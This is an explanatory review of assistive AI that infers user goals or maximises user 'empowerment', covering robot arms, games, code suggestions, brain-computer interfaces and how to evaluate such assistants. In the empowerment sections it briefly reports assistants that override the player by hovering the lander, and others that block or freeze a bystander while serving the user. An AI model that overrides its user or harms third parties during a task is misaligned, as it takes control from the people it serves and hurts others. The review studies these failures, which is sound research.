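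An assistant can do without verdicts and skilled examples by trying to increase the user's *empowerment*, which measures how much the user's actions can influence what happens. In a simple world without chance, it is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the user can bring about. A person on a grid with heavy blocks on all four sides can only stay put, which gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits over one step. Moving one block away lets them either stay or step out, which gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) adds this quantity to the assistant's reward. The assistant would move a block so that the person can walk out, without needing to know where they want to go.

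They compared it with goal inference in such a grid, where a simulated person started in the centre, surrounded by blocks. The average number of steps includes only successful attempts.

| Assistant | Success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two options, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two options, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from all squares | 50% | 2.3 |
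| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference worked best when the assistant had a short, correct list of possible goals. When it failed, the assistant had put a block on the square the person wanted. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and neither made progress. An empowerment assistant would have moved the block. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, which seems right given how each one fails.

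Empowerment is hard to compute for a moving spacecraft, so the Lunar Lander study approximated it by the variance of the final positions in ten random simulations from each state. Twenty people played 50 attempts with an assistant based on Reddy and colleagues' method and 50 with one that also received a bonus for higher variance. The bonus raised success from 17% to 33%, mainly by keeping the craft slow and stable. The assistant with the bonus still used feedback about the landings, so the study shows that empowerment can supplement such feedback but not that it can replace it.

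When the bonus had too much weight, the assistant overrode the player and hovered, because a craft that has landed can't go anywhere else. Reaching many other goals also reduces a person's later options. Myers and colleagues give the example of having a child, which leaves a family with fewer options for holidays but which an assistant should not try to prevent.

Myers and colleagues' own method measures *effective* empowerment, which counts the influence of the user's actual behaviour instead of the most influence the user could have. Someone who can move in four directions but only ever goes left or right, equally often, has 1 bit of effective empowerment per step instead of the possible 2. Neural networks estimate how much more predictable the future becomes once the user's action is known, and the assistant's reward is this estimate. Myers and colleagues also prove that high effective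 empowerment guarantees a certain average reward for the user. Although the algorithm doesn't need a user model, the proof assumes a noisy-rational user who can reach every state, a long enough horizon and rewards spread evenly over the states.

They tested it only with simulated people. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, their assistant scored about 91 points in a cramped kitchen, compared with 39 for one that inferred the reward and 5 for Du and colleagues' method. An assistant acting at random scored 69, more than either of those two, so beating them is weak evidence that the new assistant works well.

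In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to people writing code. Writing predictable text gives the programmer little influence over the result, so the assistant should write it and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. They trained a language model on the longest continuation whose combined probability stayed above a threshold. If the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4, the running products are 0.98, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.34. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to suggest the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

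Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained one limited to short suggestions, and 78% preferred the trained one. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted less of the accepted text. But it made only about 208 suggestions per person, compared with the other's 333, so people accepted roughly 17 from it and 21 from the other. It helped by interrupting and overreaching less rather than by supplying more code. The study covered only competitive programming problems, which state the goal and leave open only how to reach it.

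Increasing the user's influence can reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grids with movable boxes. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment left the bystander with less empowerment than a randomly acting assistant did in 27 to 56% of layouts, depending on what actions it could take. In some layouts, it stayed on the square the bystander was trying to reach.

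Inferring the user's goal was no safer for the bystander, whose influence fell in 49 to 96% of layouts. The highest figure came from an assistant that could freeze the bystander for three steps, perhaps because freezing removed an obstacle to the user's goal. When this assistant maximised the user's empowerment instead, it reduced the bystander's influence in 27% of layouts. Yang and colleagues also tried maximising the sum of both people's empowerment. In the layouts where the user-only version had done harm, this raised the bystander's influence about half the time and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals.

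## Testing whether the inference and the help work

A test has to measure separately whether the assistant infers the right goal and whether the user is better off. An assistant can prevent crashes without inferring any goal, and it can still annoy a user whose goal it has inferred correctly. A faster finish is evidence only about whether the user is better off, and it doesn't show why the user was faster.

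### Scoring the inferred goal

Testers need to know the user's true goal to score an inference, so most studies assign one, such as a particular cup. Jain and Argall also asked people to change goals partway through some attempts, and marked the moment of each change with a button press.

*Accuracy over time* is the share of an attempt during which the right goal is the most probable one. Jain and Argall counted a prediction only if the most probable goal led the next by more than 30 percentage points, and treated anything closer as uncertain. The *time to the correct goal* is how long the right goal takes to become the most probable and stay there. It is best given both in seconds and as a fraction of the attempt, because when the goal is found in the last tenth of a movement, little of the movement is left to assist.

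*Calibration* is how closely the assistant's probabilities match the actual frequencies. Of the goals it gives a probability of 0.8, about 80% should be the user's goal. If two goals are equally common, an assistant that always gives each 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which one the user has, so calibration is informative only alongside accuracy.

*Log loss* combines the two. It is −log of the probability the assistant gives the true goal, averaged over the attempt, so lower is better. In this invented example, two assistants watch the same user reach for one of two cups.

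| Time | A's probability for the right cup | A's loss | B's probability for the right cup | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| 2 seconds | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 3 seconds | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 4 seconds | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Average | | 0.45 | | 1.01 |

B is confidently right at three of the four moments under Jain and Argall's 30-point rule, and A at only two. But B's log loss is more than twice A's, and worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by always predicting 0.5. Nearly all of that loss comes from the first second. Log loss is the better measure if B pulls hard on the arm during that second. If B always waits two seconds before helping, the early mistake does no harm and B is the better assistant.

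### Measuring the help

Success and completion time are the simplest measures of help. Researchers usually measure effort by joystick input, time spent steering or the number of mode switches. But some of that steering may be unnecessary. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) points out that users keep steering after the robot has inferred their intent, because they can't tell that it has. They also tend to notice a wrong inference only once the robot is clearly moving the wrong way.

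*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) measured corrections by counting how often the inferred goal changed during an attempt. A low count is good only if the inferred goal is right, since an assistant that never changes its inference scores zero even when it is wrong. The 25 participants used a robot arm to stock shelves and sort recycling. They saw what the assistant had inferred on a tablet or heard it through headphones, in more or less detail, while the inference and blending methods stayed the same.

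Compared with no feedback, all four kinds of feedback significantly increased the share of time the algorithm inferred the right goal and reduced the number of times the inferred goal changed. Since the algorithm was identical, people must have steered differently when they knew what it had inferred. An inference method's accuracy therefore depends partly on the feedback users get, so a fair comparison of two methods has to use the same feedback for both. Trust rose significantly only with the simplest visual display, a box around the inferred object, and only in the more cluttered recycling task.

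The user's sense of control needs its own measure. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) had 24 people guide a robot arm to a can while the assistant's share of control was 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. People then rated four statements, including one that the arm moved "as if it was obeying my will". All four ratings fell as the assistant's share rose, although the arm took shorter paths. The researchers had given the assistant the goal, so wrong guesses can't explain the lower ratings.

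Collier and colleagues propose measuring the angle between the user's command and the movement the robot executes, which the robot could compute as it moves. When a user pushes straight forward and the arm moves 0.3 to the left and 0.9 forward, the angle is 18 degrees. In the study, users felt less in control when the angle was larger. However, giving the assistant a larger share of control tends to both increase the angle and weaken the user's sense of control, so the study doesn't show that the angle provides information beyond the assistant's share.

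They also let people set the assistant's share of control with a dial. In about 54% of 192 attempts, the average setting was at or near 50%, where the dial started. In two-thirds of attempts, nobody moved the dial during the attempt. Some people may have wanted an even split, but others probably just left the dial alone. Varying the starting position would have helped to distinguish the two groups.

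### Choosing the comparisons

Comparing the assistant with unaided control shows whether it helps. To learn what to improve, researchers can also compare it with the same assistant when it has been told the goal, and with a robot that knows the goal and does everything itself.

Suppose a task takes people 60 seconds alone, 45 with an assistant that infers their goal, and 40 with an assistant that is told the goal, while the robot alone takes 30. The assistant saves 20 seconds when it is told the goal and 15 when it has to infer it, so better inference could save roughly 5 more. The robot alone is another 10 seconds faster because the user is no longer partly in control. If people had instead taken 58 seconds with the assistant that was told the goal, even perfect inference would save only about 2 seconds over working alone, and the builder should work on how the assistant helps.

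Users may think the 10 seconds are worthwhile. Collier and colleagues describe an earlier three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries needed significantly less effort with full autonomy but were, on average, more satisfied with manual control.

People also improve with practice. If everyone starts unaided and takes ten seconds less in the second half because of experience, an assistant that does nothing will seem to save ten seconds. Counterbalancing means half the participants start with the assistant and half without it, so practice benefits both conditions equally. With four versions, four orders are enough to put each version in each position once. Belsare and colleagues randomised the order and let people practise with every version beforehand.

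Counterbalancing works less well if practice carries over in only one direction. Someone who first steers alone may be well prepared for assisted steering, but someone who starts with strong help may learn little about steering. Comparing only each person's first condition avoids this problem, but uses only half the data and compares different people.

The test should also include attempts in which users change their minds and attempts at goals missing from the assistant's list. Results for each kind should be reported separately, because when most attempts are ordinary, the overall average can be good even if the assistant fails completely on the others.

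### Four inference methods on the same recordings

Jain and Argall first tested their method with twelve unimpaired novices who used a joystick. *Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics* (Jain, 2019) reports a larger test with 24 unimpaired people and six with motor impairments. Four of the six had spinal cord injuries, one had muscular dystrophy and one had cerebral palsy. Half of each group used a three-axis joystick. The other half used a sip-and-puff straw, which controls one direction at a time and so requires six modes instead of the joystick's three. In four tasks, participants moved a robot arm to fetch objects, pour, and put things in a dish rack.

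Participants first did everything without help, while four methods inferred their goals from the same movements.

| Method | Evidence it uses | Can the goal change? |
|---|---|---|
| Distance only | How close the hand is now | Yes, because it has no memory |
| Path so far | How direct the route has been | No |
| Filtered distance | How close the hand is, updated over time | Yes, with a 10% chance per update |
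| Filtered distance and commands | The same, plus a noisy-rational model of the user's commands | Yes, with a 10% chance per update |

The distance-only method rarely became confident until the end of a movement. The path method did best when the goal stayed the same, but after a change it often remained confident in the wrong goal. The method with commands recovered better. When the goal changed, its log loss was significantly lower than the path method's for unimpaired people with either interface and for impaired people with the straw. For the three impaired people with joysticks, its log loss was also lower, but not significantly.

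Jain also fitted β to each person on a practice task. Log loss was significantly lower with a person's own β than with values fitted to other people. Joystick users had higher β values than straw users, meaning their commands were closer to optimal under the model.

For the impaired participants, goals were often harder to infer from the joystick than from the straw, although the joystick can express more. Jain suggests that tremor or limited hand movement made the joystick signals noisier. That is plausible, but a different group of only three impaired people used each interface, so the difference could also come from the individuals.

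Inferring the goal of a moving arm is difficult for people too. Twelve observers watched 30 replayed movements and named the goal aloud, or said they weren't sure. They were often unsure, and the method that also used the operator's joystick commands was right more often than they were, but the observers couldn't see those commands.

Participants then repeated the tasks with help based on each of the two filtered methods. Both kinds of help significantly reduced completion times and mode switches in both groups, with either interface. Unimpaired participants finished significantly faster when the help used both commands and distance than when it used distance alone. Impaired participants rated the usefulness of the help that used both at 6.9 out of 7 with the joystick and 6.6 with the straw, compared with 5.7 and 5.8 among unimpaired participants. Jain labels 7 as strong disagreement but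 treats high scores as favourable, so the label is probably reversed.

The evidence about inference is stronger than the evidence about help. All four methods used the same recordings, so practice couldn't give any of them an advantage. But the assisted attempts always came after the unaided ones, so some of the time saved may come from practice. Jain and Argall's original account also suggests that people used the distance-only filter before the one with commands, which would give the filter with commands a further advantage. Every goal was on the assistant's list, so the study doesn't test what happens when one is missing.

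### Why simulated users flatter the assistant

Builders often simulate users with the same noisy-rational model, and the same β, that the assistant uses to interpret their actions. If the simulated goals are also drawn from the assistant's prior, Bayes' rule guarantees that its beliefs will be calibrated. Such a test can reveal programming errors but not whether the model fits real users.

The difference can be large, as in the example of the two cups on the rail. With β = 1, a simulated user makes five separate choices from the assistant's own table of probabilities. After five updates, the right cup is ahead 94% of the time and the average log loss is 0.10. If a slower user instead makes one choice from the same table and holds it for all five updates, the right cup is ahead only 67% of the time and the average log loss is 1.07, which is worse than guessing. Most of that loss comes from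 the 9% of attempts in which the user holds the wrong button.

A more demanding simulation gives users flaws that the assistant doesn't model, such as delay, a false belief about the controls or a goal that isn't on the assistant's list. Researchers can also train simulated users on recordings of people, as Laidlaw and colleagues did in Minecraft. But these users repeat habits from the recordings, which may not include how people react to the assistant being tested.

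### What four to twelve people can show

Many studies in this field have four to twelve participants. A sample this small can show a large, consistent effect, especially when each person tries both conditions. It is much less useful for detecting small differences, comparing kinds of users or ruling out uncommon harms.

A simple test is to count how many people did better with the assistant. If it made no difference, each person would be equally likely to do better or worse. With four people, the chance that all four would change in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%, so even a unanimous result misses the usual 5% threshold. With six people, the chance of a unanimous result is about 3%. With twelve, at least ten must change in the same direction to meet the threshold.

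More attempts per person give a more precise result for those people. If four pilots each fly forty times, the 160 flights may show clearly that the assistant helped those four, but it might not help a fifth who steers differently.

Uncommon problems are the hardest to rule out. If none of twelve participants has a serious problem, the true rate among similar users could still be as high as 22% (95% confidence limit). With four participants, the limit is 53%. Most participants are also young, unimpaired volunteers, so even a larger sample of them may provide little evidence about someone with a tremor who will use the arm every day.

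### A brain-computer interface with a copilot

In a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues tested an assistant they called an AI copilot with four people who controlled devices through a cap that records the brain's electrical activity. One program decoded these signals into movements, and the copilot then inferred the user's goal and helped to reach it. Three of the participants had no motor impairment and the fourth was paralysed from the waist down, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025).

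In one task, four participants moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. In the other, they used a robot arm to move four blocks to set positions. All four participants were significantly faster with the copilot on both tasks. The paralysed participant took about six and a half minutes to move the blocks with the copilot and couldn't complete the task without it.

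A later review, *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, reports that the copilot raised the rate of reaching cursor targets 2.1-fold for the unimpaired participants and 3.9-fold for the paralysed one. On the arm task, the paralysed participant succeeded 93% of the time with the copilot and failed without it.

These figures don't show how much of the gain came from inferring the goal, because a copilot can also help by steadying the cursor or placing a block precisely once it is near a target. Testing a copilot that is given the goal would show how much further better inference could improve performance. Replacing the user's signals with random ones would show how much the copilot achieves without the user's intent. The review lists unknown targets and changing surroundings as subjects for future research.

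In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), the neuroengineer Eduardo Fernández calls the study a preliminary proof of concept. He notes that it had only one patient and no control group, was not a randomised trial, and used tasks that weren't designed to resemble daily life. Comparing each person with and without the copilot partly makes up for the missing control group, but having only one patient is a more serious limitation. The patient's larger gain fits the idea that help is more useful when control is harder, but one person isn't enough to establish this. People paralysed from the waist down can usually use their hands, so this patient also doesn't represent the people who most need to control a device by brain signals alone.

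### From symptom to likely cause

Recordings of the user's commands, the assistant's belief and the executed movement can help a builder trace a failure. The table lists the causes to check first.

| Symptom | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The arm pulls steadily towards one object while the user steers away | The real goal is missing from the list, or the assistant counts its own movements as evidence | See whether random pressing explains the commands better than any listed goal, then recompute the belief from the user's commands alone |
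| Help arrives late | β is too low, the threshold is too high, or the goals require the same movements at first | Find when the right goal took the lead and compare that with when the help began |
| The arm overshoots and reverses after the user stops | Delayed video, slow reactions or a smoothing filter | Match each command to the picture the user saw at the time, and measure the lag of the whole system |
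| One slip makes the assistant confident in the wrong goal | β is too high, or one held command counts as many choices | Refit β on known goals and allow for repeated commands |
| The inferred goal flips back and forth | The assumed chance of changing goals is too high, or the signal is noisy | Ask users whether they really changed their minds |
| The belief never recovers after the user changes goals | The model assumes a fixed goal | Repeat the attempt with a small chance of switching at each step |
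| The user makes the same error in the same direction every time | The user misunderstands how the machine moves | Pause and ask where the machine will be in one second |
| The user keeps steering although the assistant has the right goal | The user can't tell what the assistant has inferred | Display the inferred goal and see whether steering decreases |
| The user fights the assistant although the goal is right | The route is wrong for this user, or the assistant takes too much control | Tell the assistant the goal, then vary the route and its share of control separately |
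| The assistant works in simulation but fails with people | The simulated users share its assumptions | Test it on simulated users with delays, false beliefs and unlisted goals |
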